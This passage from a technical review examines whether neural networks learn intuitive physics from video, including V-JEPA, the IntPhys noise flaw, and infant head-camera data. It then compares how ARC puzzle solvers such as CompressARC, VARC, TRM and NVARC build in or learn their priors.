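V-JEPA also failed on gravity and solidity in InfLevel, but those failures are less informative. Even a person would need to have seen an earlier scene that shows what the objects are like, and V-JEPA can process only three or four seconds of video at a time.

V-JEPA still scored over 70% on every property in IntPhys when trained on only 128 hours of internet tutorials, such as cooking videos. But it went through those hours roughly 2,000 times, processing the equivalent of 30 years of video. The kind of video also mattered, since training only on short clips of simple actions, such as throwing something, left the network almost at chance.

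Garrido and colleagues concluded that a network can acquire intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. Their best evidence was their network's score on IntPhys, a benchmark that later turned out to have a serious flaw.

### A faulty test and a harder one

The simulator that made the IntPhys videos added faint noise to each scene, one or two brightness levels out of 255. When the designers joined two scenes to make an impossible clip, the noise changed at the join. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote a short program that checks only for this change in the background. The program does not represent objects or motion, yet it identified the impossible clip in 99.8% of 6,480 pairs.

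When they repaired the clips by making the noise continuous across the join, their own best network dropped from 99% to 71%, and the largest version of V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to V-JEPA, dropped from 92% to 65%. Three sizes of V-JEPA 2 scored between 58% and 69%. They did not retest the original V-JEPA, so nobody knows how much of its 98% came from the noise. Scores on the repaired clips are still well above chance, and Garrido and colleagues' results on GRASP and InfLevel come from different videos. Networks therefore seem to learn something about objects from ordinary video, but much less than the 98% suggested.

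Meta had already released a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), with 1,416 realistic simulated videos about permanence, solidity, continuity and whether objects keep their properties. Objects pass out of sight for longer than in earlier tests, sometimes because the camera turns away. People judged 96% of the main set correctly. V-JEPA 2 reached 57.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the tested language models that accept video, reached 56%. Both model scores are the best of several runs with different settings.

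By November 2026, the two kinds of model no longer scored alike on IntPhys 2. Villar-Corrales and colleagues found that networks trained only to predict video or sound remained at chance, between 47% and 54%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 77% and Google's Gemini-4 Argon scored 75%, even though these large general-purpose models had to judge each video without its matching partner. Their training has thus supplied a good part of what the test requires, but it includes far more text, images and video than any child meets.

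### What the prediction error measures

Critics of the infant studies objected that babies may look longer at an event for reasons other than surprise. Prediction errors raise the same problem, but researchers can test many of the alternative explanations directly in a network.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In some clips the ball stopped at the height of the platform, and in others it kept falling. The impossible events were stopping over the opening and falling through the platform. V-JEPA 2's prediction error was larger when the ball stopped, whichever was underneath. The error was therefore larger for the impossible event over the opening, but smaller for the impossible event over the platform.

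A researcher who had tested only the opening would have concluded that the network understood support. Hristov and colleagues also classified clips as impossible when their error exceeded a fixed threshold, but this wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips. In a separate test with a smaller V-JEPA 2, repeating a single frame could raise the error, even though a still picture breaks no physical law. Changing the colours throughout a clip could lower the error.

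*LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that another small network's error rose when an object jumped to a random place. Hristov and colleagues found that the network's error also rose when only the colours changed, so a rise in error does not by itself show that the network has detected an impossible movement.

Averaging over the whole picture can also mislead. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked the part of each clip where the impossible event becomes visible and compared the error there with the error for the whole clip. For an early stage of one network, the two measures gave different results on 43 of 150 pairs. Nineteen of these pairs counted as correct only because of errors elsewhere in the picture. Another network scored about 80% on continuity by the usual measure but 54% on the marked part alone.

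A network could also hold information about physics that its prediction error does not show. Researchers look for it by training a simple classifier on the network's internal activations. Hristov and colleagues' classifier, trained on V-JEPA 2's activations, distinguished possible from impossible clips in IntPhys 2 with about 58% accuracy. The same method identified which of four visual styles a clip had with 98% accuracy. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports accuracies between roughly 55% and 68% for a wider range of networks, including some that generate video. The networks seem to hold only slightly more information about physics than their chance-level prediction-error scores suggest.

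### Video from children's head cameras

A child's view is shakier and more repetitive than internet video, which is edited, well lit and usually filmed to keep the action in view. To study what can be learned from a child's view, researchers have fitted children with head cameras. The SAYCam collection has 472 hours of video from three children aged 6 to 32 months, who each wore the camera for about two hours a week. BabyView, a newer collection, has 868 hours from 34 children aged about 5 months to 5 years.

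Emin Orhan, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained general-purpose networks on SAYCam and found that the networks learned useful descriptions of objects without labels. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such training also teaches physics. V-JEPA trained on SAYCam scored 50% on IntPhys 2, and one of Orhan's networks, which fills in missing pixels, scored 53%. The version of V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%, and V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%.

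Su and colleagues concluded that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough, and suggested adding information about the child's own movements. But every network failed the test, so the results can't show whether children's video is better or worse than other video as training data. The training may also have been too short. Xu and Cai calculated from the released files that the SAYCam network processed only about 467,000 clips, nearly 600 times fewer than the original V-JEPA.

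Some later results with the same kind of data are much better. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on pairs of video frames less than half a second apart. The network receives the whole first frame and a random tenth of the second frame, and has to fill in the rest. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few patches from the second mainly add information about how things have moved.

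After training, the researchers use the network to find objects in a still picture. They shift one small patch, say on the handle of a cup, and have the network predict the rest of the scene. If it predicts that the whole cup moves and the table stays still, the pixels that move together count as one object. On a test named after Spelke, the network did about as well as some systems trained on thousands of outlines drawn by people, but not as well as the best of them.

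Aw and colleagues also tested short events in which a hand moves an object that holds together, supports another object or pushes it. The network came close to 100% in almost every category. V-JEPA 2 did too after its usual training, but not when it was trained only on BabyView. Both methods used the same 868 hours of BabyView video, so a failure can reflect how a network learns even when the data contain what it needs. Training on 132 hours from a single child gave similar results on most tasks, even when the network received the recordings only once, in chronological order.

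The physics test was fairly easy because the network was given the hand's final position, and a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than a picture in which nothing had changed. The test did not measure whether the network expects hidden objects to persist, because the network works with two frames and has no memory beyond them. Nobody has yet matched this success for object permanence using children's video.

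Besides an ordinary learning method, the network's designers also supplied the rule that things which move together belong to one object, and the procedure that applies it. Infants seem to use the same rule when they see a partly hidden rod move as a whole. Aw and colleagues accept that the rule was built in and call their position a form of "architectural nativism", in which the procedures are innate and the content is learned. They place it between Sutton's view and the view that infants start with rich knowledge of the world. A sceptic could reply that a rule for what counts as an object is already a good part of the concept of an object. In favour of their position, the rule is short enough for a genome to pass on, and the network still had to learn which things move together.

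Networks can also learn from these recordings which words go with which objects, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026). *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extends that research from one SAYCam child to all three. A network could match the word "ball" to pictures of balls without predicting that a hidden ball persists, or the reverse.

### How much experience is that?

Aw and colleagues assume that a young child is awake for about ten hours a day. At that rate, the amounts of video convert as follows. The last column includes repeats and relies on rough estimates of clip length.

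| Network and source of video | Different hours of video | Equivalent in waking days | Total processed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, internet tutorials (Garrido and colleagues) | 128 | 13 | about 30 years |
| V-JEPA, SAYCam (Su and colleagues) | 472 | 47 | about 260 hours |
| V-JEPA, BabyView (Xu and Cai) | up to 868 | 87 | about 1,500 hours |
| Two-frame network, BabyView (Aw and colleagues) | 868 | 87 | about 950 hours |

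By the same assumption, an infant who passes the drawbridge test at three and a half months has been awake for roughly 1,000 hours. All four networks received less video than that if each hour is counted once. If repeats are counted, the tutorials amount to 30 years of continuous video, which would take a person about 72 years of waking life to watch. Which count is fairer depends on how much a baby's brain replays the same experience, for instance during sleep, and researchers cannot yet measure that.

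The children in these recordings were also too old for a close comparison. SAYCam begins at 6 months and BabyView at about 5, when infants already pass most hidden-object tests. Infants of that age can hold things, and they soon crawl towards whatever interests them. A two-month-old mostly sees what others put in front of it, and less sharply. Even if a network learns about objects from a toddler's view, that does not show that a younger baby could have learned the same from its own.

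If a network learned object permanence from exactly what a baby sees in its first ten weeks, this would show that the experience is enough to learn it from, but the baby might still have been born with the ability.

### Networks with a chick's view

Researchers can give a model almost exactly the same experience as a newly hatched chick. Justin Wood's laboratory raised chicks in chambers where they saw a single object, then rebuilt the chambers in a video-game engine and recorded what a simulated animal saw as it moved around. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) used these images to train transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Both the chicks and the transformers learned to recognize the object from new angles.

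This result shows that transformers, which have a reputation for needing enormous amounts of data, can learn one visual skill from very little. The training method did add its own bias toward treating views that follow closely in time as views of the same thing. Chicks may rely on a similar bias, since Wood's laboratory found in other experiments that they need to see objects move smoothly before they can recognize them from new angles.

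Recognizing an object from a new angle doesn't require knowing that it still exists when hidden behind a screen, so the comparison doesn't test the ability for which chicks provide the strongest evidence of an innate prior. Training could also begin with simulated experience from before birth. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports that such training gives a network the organization of a newborn's visual system. The idea is similar to Spelke's speculation about brain activity before birth.

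### Abstract data before text or pictures

The regularities behind ARC's priors also occur in artificial patterns, which are easy to generate and contain no facts about the world. In a cellular automaton, for example, each cell of a grid repeatedly changes according to the states of its neighbours. To predict the next grid, a model must infer the rule from earlier grids, much as an ARC solver infers a rule from demonstrations.

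Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained language models on data from automata whose rules are small neural networks before training them on any text. The models had between 400 million and 3 billion weights, and the early training used 164 million tokens (symbols or pieces of words). It improved the models' later predictions of text by up to 6% and let them reach a given level of performance up to 1.6 times faster. It also helped more than early training on 1.6 billion tokens of good ordinary text.

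*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports similar benefits from formal languages and simple algorithms. Models trained first on such material, which made up only 0.1% to 0.3% of the data, did better on text, computer code and informal mathematics than models trained the standard way. The improvement on code depended especially on the attention layers, which relate one part of the input to another.

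Such training can help with pictures too, even if it contains none. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) describes a transformer trained first on sequences of abstract symbols with no two-dimensional layout and then on natural images. The benefit came from the way symbols in a sequence depended on one another, as when a closing bracket has to match an opening one that may be far away.

These experiments support the prediction that the kind of pre-training data matters as well as the amount. They are weaker evidence about Core Knowledge, because the researchers measured progress on text, code and images but did not test whether the networks had acquired notions such as an object or an enclosed region. The networks might instead have learned to keep track of distant symbols. Children do not learn by watching cellular automata, so the results show what data can do for machines but do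 not address the question about infants.

### Writing a prior and training it in

In the cellular automata experiments, researchers choose the training data and then test what the network has learned from them. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, start instead by choosing the prior, which they write down as a probability for every task the learner might face. They sample many tasks from this distribution and train a network to learn each new one quickly, a step called meta-learning. One common version of meta-learning, described in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), looks for starting weights from which the network can learn a new task with a little ordinary training.

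Suppose a researcher wants a network to favour contact over fixed distances in puzzles where a red shape slides towards a blue one. The researcher would generate thousands of these puzzles, with the red shape stopping on contact in 90% of them and moving a fixed distance in the other 10%. The network would train briefly on each puzzle's demonstrations and then attempt its test grid, and after each attempt a program would adjust the network's starting weights. If this works, the network should apply the contact rule the next time the demonstrations fit both rules. The preference would exist only in the network's weights, since no part of its design specifies contact.

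McCoy and Griffiths used a small language as each task and tested the network on artificial languages and in more natural settings. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) applies the same three steps to learning concepts. The method is general because it needs only a prior that one can draw examples from and a network capable of meta-learning.

Even if a network needs a particular prior to learn quickly, its designer doesn't have to build that prior into its structure, because the network can acquire it through distillation. But a person still has to state the prior precisely enough to generate tasks from it, which is the work Sutton hoped to avoid. That may be easy for counting or symmetry. For objectness, someone would have to decide how often touching patches of different colours belong together, how often a shape continues behind another, and what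 happens when two shapes meet.

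## Puzzle solvers without outside data

Some ARC solvers use no text, photographs or video, and any that learn use only ARC puzzles or similar ones. Interpreting their scores requires accounting for everything the designers supplied. A network "trained from scratch" may still have been given recoloured and rotated copies of each puzzle, extra examples generated by human-written programs, and a grid format that already marks which cells are neighbours.

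Researchers usually test these solvers on the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 or the 120 of ARC-AGI-2, and allow two tries at each test grid.

### Libraries of hand-written operations

A programmer competing as icecuber wrote the library of operations that won the 2020 competition. *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021) lists "Move", "getSize" and "count" among the operations and reports that the library solved 21% of the test puzzles. Contestants could not see those puzzles, so the library worked on at least some rules its author had never studied.

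Later designers gave their solvers more structure. Michael Hodel's ARC-DSL came with a solution program for each of the 400 training puzzles, which proves that one small language can express all of those rules. Hodel wrote the programs himself, so they don't show that a search would find them. *Modular Learning and Reasoning on ARC*, a project at CBMM, an MIT research centre, encoded Core Knowledge priors as separate modules and used a neural network to guide the search for combinations of them.

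Other solvers turn each grid into a graph before they search. Every object becomes a node with a colour, a size and a position, and links between nodes record relations such as touching. "Slide red until it touches blue" is then one operation on one node, whereas a program that works cell by cell has to move every red cell. But a mistake in grouping the cells can make the search fail, so the solver may have to try several groupings.

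In *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Joffe and Eliasmith (2025) designed an object-based DSL around human inductive biases. They believe their solver is the most cognitively plausible so far, but it solved only 3% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Human-like priors are evidently not enough without a good way to combine them.

A DSL limits which programs a solver can write, so the search fails if none of them solves the task. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) describes another failure, in which the DSL can express the right program but the search runs out of time before finding it. A search can also stop at a wrong program that happens to fit the demonstrations.

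### Proposing, checking and ranking programs

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a solver with no neural network that looks for the programs that best compress a puzzle's demonstrations. An earlier ARC solver, built by Ferré in 2021 and cited in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), also searched for explanations that compress the grids.

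AlexNot generates its proposals through an evolutionary search, which repeatedly changes candidate programs and keeps the better ones. Pattern-matchers based on Core Knowledge priors guide this search. In the puzzle with the green outline, a pattern-matcher might detect that every changed cell lies inside a green shape and suggest a program that begins by finding enclosed cells.

A solver of this kind checks each program against the demonstrations, then ranks the programs by the sum of an error penalty and a complexity penalty. Suppose "fill the inside" and "colour a black cell if its row has green on both sides" both fit the demonstrations perfectly, but the first takes 20 bits to write down and the second takes 26. If each extra bit halves a program's prior probability, the first program is 2^6, or 64, times as likely as the second.

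A ten-bit program that turns every black cell yellow is even shorter. But if the demonstrations have black margins, it colours those too, and listing the corrections would take far more than the ten bits it saves. AlexNot keeps an approximate probability distribution over answers instead of a single answer, which suits a contest with two tries because the solver can use the second on its second most probable answer.

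AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%). Each puzzle took 30 seconds of CPU time and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger call this "on par" with the top three private scores of 2025, which were 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6% according to ARC Prize. The comparison is generous to AlexNot, since anyone can study the public puzzles while designing a solver. However, ARC Prize had removed or redesigned puzzles that brute-force search could solve easily, so ARC-AGI-2 puts search programs at a disadvantage.

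Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the language-model solver that won in 2025. The pair scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, compared with NVARC's 24.0%. The hand-written ideas seem to solve some puzzles that NVARC misses, though part of the gain could come from a different set of test puzzles.

### One small network for each puzzle

Isaac Liao and Albert Gu applied the idea of compression to neural networks in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, which took third place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. Their solver, CompressARC, starts a new network with random weights for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone. The network has only about 76,000 weights.

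The network doesn't turn an input grid into an output grid. It receives a block of numbers, random at first, and has to draw every grid in the puzzle, including the test output that nobody has shown it. Training adjusts both the weights and the distribution from which the numbers come, so as to make the following sum as small as possible:

description length = bits for the block of numbers + bits to correct the known grids

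The network gives a probability for each colour in each cell, and correcting a cell takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the right colour. At the start, when all ten colours are about equally likely, a cell takes 3.3 bits and a 6-by-6 grid takes about 120 bits. Once the network gives every right colour a probability of 0.99, the grid takes about half a bit.

The network could reach that point by storing each yellow cell separately in its block of numbers, but this would use many bits. A single rule that colours the enclosed cells in every demonstration takes fewer. The missing test output doesn't count towards the sum, because the solver isn't given it. The network fills it in using whatever rule best shortened the description of the other grids.

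Liao and Gu built several symmetries into the network's structure. It initially treats all colours alike, and does the same for rotations, reflections and the order of the demonstrations. Swapping red and blue throughout a puzzle would therefore only swap them in the answer. When a rule depends on a particular colour or direction, the network has to use bits to record that. Some layers also carry information in straight lines across the grid, which suits puzzles where something moves or grows until it meets an obstacle.

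CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and about 35% of the easier training puzzles, taking roughly 20 minutes per puzzle. It used no data beyond the puzzle it was solving, but Liao and Gu supplied the ideas that colours are interchangeable and that straight lines matter.

### The grid as an image

A network that treats a grid as a picture needs some way to represent where each cell is. Wenhao Li, Yudong Xu and colleagues studied this in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (2024). A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and learns how they relate to one another. The standard vision transformer failed on most ARC training puzzles, even with a million examples of each.

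Li and colleagues then gave the network single cells as input, along with better information about two-dimensional positions and labels from a program that divides the grid into objects. With these changes, their system, ViTARC, came close to 100% on more than half of the 400 training puzzles. But it used a separate network for each puzzle, and Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) point out in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* that it could not solve any puzzle it had not trained on. The ViTARC results therefore show what helps a network carry out a rule when examples are plentiful, but not what helps it find one from three demonstrations.

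Hu and colleagues built a vision transformer that does work on new puzzles. VARC has 18 million weights and handles a puzzle as follows:

1. It enlarges the input grid by a random whole number and places it somewhere on a 64-by-64 canvas.
2. It divides the canvas into 1,024 patches, each two squares wide and two high, and records each patch's row and column.
3. Before it meets any test puzzle, it trains on all 400 training puzzles together. Each puzzle has its own learned code, which tells the network which rule to apply.
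4. For a new puzzle, it starts a new code and trains for about 70 seconds on the demonstrations and on rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of them.
5. It predicts the test output from 510 random views of the input, and submits the two most common answers.

Hu and colleagues call the third step offline training. On ARC-AGI-1, VARC scored 35.9% with a single view and one try. Voting over many views raised this to 49.8%, and allowing a second try raised it to 54.5%. Voting probably helps so much because one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong, and stray errors tend to differ from view to view.

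To find out which spatial assumptions mattered, the researchers started from a plain version and added one feature at a time:

| Version of VARC | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Plain version, with positions along a single line | 26.8% |
| Row and column positions added | 43.0% |
| Patches that can span several grid cells added | 45.4% |
| Free placement anywhere on the canvas added | 48.3% |
| Random enlargement added | 54.5% |

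Hu and colleagues gained 16.2 points by adding row and column positions, apparently by far the largest gain from any feature. But the finished model lost only 3.5 points when they put its positions back on a single line. The other features apparently provide much of the same information, since patches already group nearby squares and varied placement gives the network many chances to learn which squares belong next to each other. How much a prior contributes therefore depends on which other priors are present.

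The last two features are training examples, not parts of the network. VARC learns to treat a large square like a small one by seeing the same grids at different sizes. Hu and colleagues also tested convolutional networks, which have locality and position-independence built in more firmly. These did somewhat worse than the vision transformer at each of three network sizes, with a best score of 48.3%. For this task, teaching a regularity through examples worked at least as well as building it into the architecture.

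Without any offline training, VARC scored 26.4%. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that some puzzles can be solved *tabula rasa* (from a blank slate). The network did not start entirely from scratch, however, because it still had two-dimensional positions, patches and altered copies of each puzzle. Adding offline training roughly doubled the score.

### Small networks that repeat their work

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won first prize in the same paper awards for the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM has only 7 million weights and makes up for its size by applying one two-layer network repeatedly. It keeps a current answer and a separate set of working notes. In each round, the network revises the notes four times, using the puzzle and the current answer, and then uses the notes to revise the answer once. A cycle of three rounds runs the network 15 times, and TRM can go through up to 16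 cycles, for 240 runs in all.

TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, published in November, replaced the notes and the answer with a single memory, which changes after each run by this rule:

new memory = (1 − a) × old memory + a × network's output

Parts of the memory where the rate *a* is 1 hold only the latest output, while parts where it is 1/13, the lowest rate in the ARC version, change slowly and average over many runs. The model takes its answer only from the slower half. This simpler version, STRM, scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. The improvement is about 22 puzzles on ARC-AGI-1 and less than one puzzle out of 120 on ARC-AGI-2.

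Slow averaging is an assumption about how to work through a problem, not about objects or space. When data was scarce, removing it cut STRM's score on a set of hard sudokus from 91% to 55%, even though the network still solved 99% of its training puzzles. Sutton's objection to built-in knowledge of the world does not apply to a general method like this one.

TRM and STRM also qualify the finding that transformers need two-dimensional positions. Both read a grid as one long sequence of symbols. Glass and colleagues gave STRM only each symbol's place in that sequence, and it still scored 50%. Padding every grid to 30 by 30 helps, because it keeps the row length the same across puzzles.

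The recursion may not be essential. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an ordinary small transformer that matched TRM's published score on ARC-AGI-1 after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card. It scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The model gives each cell a position in three dimensions, since every example contains two grids, and gives each puzzle its own learned code, as VARC does.

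Vakde's model and the original TRM both train on the demonstrations of all the test puzzles together, without seeing the test answers. The rules allow this, but it lets a solver learn from hundreds of other test puzzles before it answers one. VARC trains on each test puzzle separately. Surprisingly, Hu and colleagues found that VARC did about ten points worse when it trained on all of them at once, perhaps because it lost what it had learned in offline training.

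### Architecture or training?

VARC's published score on ARC-AGI-1 is ten points higher than TRM's, but the two networks had trained on different examples and for different lengths of time. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) compared them on more equal terms. Both networks trained only on the 1,302 demonstration pairs in the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles and on rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of those pairs. Both then attempted the evaluation puzzles one at a time.

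The researchers varied how many versions of each puzzle a network saw (51 or 1,001) and how many examples it processed in total, both offline and at test time. They also included runs with no offline training. This gave 20 combinations for each network, with these best scores:

| Network | No offline training | Best with offline training |
|---|---|---|
| VARC | 35.5% | 40.0% |
| TRM | 19.6% | 37.5% |

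VARC led TRM by about 16 points when the networks had only the test puzzle to learn from, and by 2.5 points with offline training. One would expect the lead to shrink like this if learning can replace a built-in bias towards images. But VARC has more than twice as many weights as TRM, and the researchers ran each combination of network and training only once. They designed the study to measure how each network responds to training, not to decide which design is better.

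Test-time training had the most consistent effect. Increasing it about twentyfold improved the score in every comparison, typically by 6.1 points for VARC and 5.4 for TRM. At the higher level, the network processed each demonstration about 100,000 times in various versions, far more repetition than a person would tolerate. Training on all 400 puzzles took 149 to 198 hours on a GPU.

Raising the number of versions from 51 to 1,001 at test time improved TRM in nine of ten comparisons but VARC in only three. In offline training, the same change made VARC worse every time. The total number of examples stayed the same, so with 1,001 versions each one appeared in training less often, perhaps too rarely for VARC to learn it properly.

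The study also suggests how much extra examples helped VARC. To reach 54.5%, Hu and colleagues added about 400,000 pairs from RE-ARC, Hodel's set of programs that generate new examples of the training puzzles. Without those pairs, VARC's best score was 40.0%, even with twenty times as much test-time training. TRM's best result was also 7 points below its published score, which was achieved with extra puzzles and by training on all the test puzzles together.

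### What the designers still supply

The systems differ in where their designers put their own knowledge:

| Solver | Built into the program or format | Added as examples | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Core Knowledge pattern-matchers, preference for simple programs | None (no network to train) | – | 13.3% |
| CompressARC | Symmetries of colour, rotation, reflection and example order; layers that work in straight lines | None | 20% | about 4% |
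| VARC | Patches, row and column positions, voting | Moved, enlarged, rotated, reflected and recoloured copies; 400,000 RE-ARC pairs | 54.5% | 8.3% |
| TRM | Fixed grid format, repeated revision, voting | About 1,000 rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of each puzzle; ConceptARC puzzles | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| STRM | Fixed grid format, slow averaging | The same examples as TRM | 50.0% | 8.3% |

Training on altered copies of puzzles is an easy way to supply a prior. A grid has eight versions under rotation and reflection. If black stays fixed as the background, the other nine colours can be swapped in 362,880 ways, which makes about 2.9 million versions of a single puzzle. Training on these versions teaches a network that colour names are arbitrary and that no direction is special. CompressARC has the same two assumptions built into its architecture. In both cases, the designers supplied knowledge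 of rotation that people may have to learn.

Such assumptions can also be wrong. A designer who adds rotated copies of training examples assumes that rotation makes no difference, as the programmers of the Go system did when they encoded the symmetry of the board. Glass and colleagues found that this assumption caused an error in TRM's training data for mazes, where the task is to mark a shortest path. A maze can have several equally short paths, and the correct answers followed a fixed rule for choosing among them. The code rotated each maze together with its marked path, but the rotated path often broke the rule. TRM scored 84.6% without the rotated copies and 11.7% with them. After Glass and colleagues recalculated the paths, it reached 94.5%.

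RE-ARC supplies a different kind of knowledge. To write a program that generates new examples of a puzzle, Hodel had to understand its rule and decide which details could vary. In the puzzle where a red shape slides three columns and touches a blue one, recoloured and rotated copies can't show whether distance or contact matters, but new examples with different gaps can. With 1,000 new pairs for each training puzzle, a network gets hundreds of times as many examples as the original puzzles contain, and many of them may resolve ambiguities that a person would resolve with a prior.

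Hodel wrote generators only for the training puzzles, so they could not reveal the rules of the evaluation puzzles. But Vakde writes that every concept the evaluation set needs also appears in the training set, which he sees as one of ARC's strengths as a test of efficient learning. This overlap also means a solver can score well on ARC-AGI-1 by learning a limited stock of concepts and recognizing them in new combinations.

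Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck describe Embed-TTT, a follow-up to VARC that keeps the network's weights fixed at test time and adjusts only the learned code for the new puzzle. This solves a significant fraction of the puzzles. For those puzzles, the network must already have been able to carry out the rule after offline training, and the demonstrations were needed only to select it.

### The harder puzzles

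ARC-AGI-2 combines several rules in one puzzle, and these solvers do much worse on it. An ensemble of VARC networks scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, about the same as the average person in *H-ARC*, but 11.1% on ARC-AGI-2. Glass and colleagues cite the Universal Reasoning Model, a looped network with twice as many layers as TRM and twice the training time, which scored 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2 with a single try. By contrast, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard for a system built on an open language model.

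The gap could mean that the small solvers lack priors that the harder puzzles need, or that they have the priors but can't combine them. AlexNot's result makes a simple shortage of priors less likely, because its designers could write in any Core Knowledge they liked and it still failed on 104 of the 120 puzzles. Joffe and Eliasmith's solver had the same trouble on easier puzzles. Hu and colleagues trained VARC only on ARC-AGI-1, so it had little practice with puzzles that combine rules the way the harder ones do.

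A newer result may narrow the gap. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in 2026. That is more than twice the Universal Reasoning Model's score, though the leaderboard uses different puzzles. Faisal doesn't name the network's makers or describe its training data. "From scratch" means only that the weights started random, so the network could still have trained on many synthetic puzzles, as the 2025 winner did. If so, its score would be better evidence of what people can teach through generated puzzles than of how well a solver can do with the original ones.

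## Puzzle solvers built on pre-trained models

Nearly all of the highest-scoring ARC solvers start from a model already trained on text, computer code and often images. By December 2026 the best of them solved more than 90% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, while networks that began with random weights had reached about 36% at most. But language models with a great deal of pre-training also did badly for years, and some of the largest gains came when researchers left the pre-trained weights unchanged and changed the system around them. The gap alone therefore does not show that pre-training supplied priors that the smaller networks lacked.

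### Early language models

Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), says that scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Developers greatly increased model size and training data over those four years, so more pre-training of the same kind was not enough to solve the benchmark.

Part of the difficulty came from presenting the puzzles as text. In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023), Yudong Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 fifty of the most straightforward ARC puzzles as text, and it solved 13. They suspected that writing a grid as text breaks up its objects. To check, they made one-dimensional puzzles, in which every grid is a single row and the cells of an object stay together. GPT-4 did better on these. Xu and colleagues then went back to the ordinary puzzles and used a separate program to find the objects in each grid. GPT-4 solved nearly twice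 as many puzzles when it received a description of the objects.

Such a description might read "a red shape of four cells, with its top left corner in row 2, column 1". The separate program has already grouped the cells into objects, so a programmer has supplied what Chollet calls cohesion. GPT-4 could evidently reason about objects it had trouble finding in rows of digits. Even with this help, it failed on about half of a set of puzzles that the researchers had chosen because they were easy.

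In May 2025, Chao Lei and colleagues went further in *From Reasoning to Generalization* and gave language models most of Chollet's list of Core Knowledge priors. Their system sorts these priors into three levels based on which ones depend on others. For example, a solver can't count objects until it has decided what the objects are. The model receives one level at a time and writes candidate programs after each, so that priors it doesn't need are less likely to distract it. This improved scores by about five percentage points, and by up to 64.52% in relative terms. A five-point gain is a 64.52% increase only if the solver started near 8%, so the largest relative gain probably went to a weak solver.

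Spelling out these ideas might have produced a larger gain if the models had lacked them altogether. The result fits Chollet's view in 2024 that language models had core knowledge but could not put together new programs. Priors may also be of limited use when stated in words, because a model can be told that some cells lie inside a boundary and still fail to identify that boundary in the digits.

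### Training on the puzzle itself

The first large improvement came from test-time training, which reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024. A year later, the NVIDIA team used it in NVARC, which won on ARC-AGI-2 with a score of 24.03%. NVARC started from a language model with four billion weights. ARC Prize (2025) describes NVARC as an ensemble that relied on synthetic data and combined an improved version of the 2024 winners' method with components based on the Tiny Recursive Model.

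When a puzzle has three demonstrations, a typical solver of this kind hides the third output and trains the model to predict it from the third input and the other two pairs. It then does the same with each of the other outputs. It also applies the same rotations, reflections and recolourings to all the grids, which turns three exercises into thousands. After a few minutes of training, the solver attempts the test grid with the adjusted weights, then restores the original weights for the next puzzle.

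The 2024 winners, a team called the ARChitects, also check each candidate answer on rotated or recoloured versions of the whole puzzle. Their solver multiplies the probabilities that the model gives the answer in each version. Suppose the model gives answer A probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 in three versions, and answer B 0.8, 0.05 and 0.4. The products are 0.1 and 0.016, so the solver submits A, although B had the higher probability in the first version. The designers built in the prior that a correct answer should stay correct when it is rotated or recoloured with the puzzle. The ARChitects came second in 2025 with 16.53%, using a new model designed to account for the grid's two dimensions.

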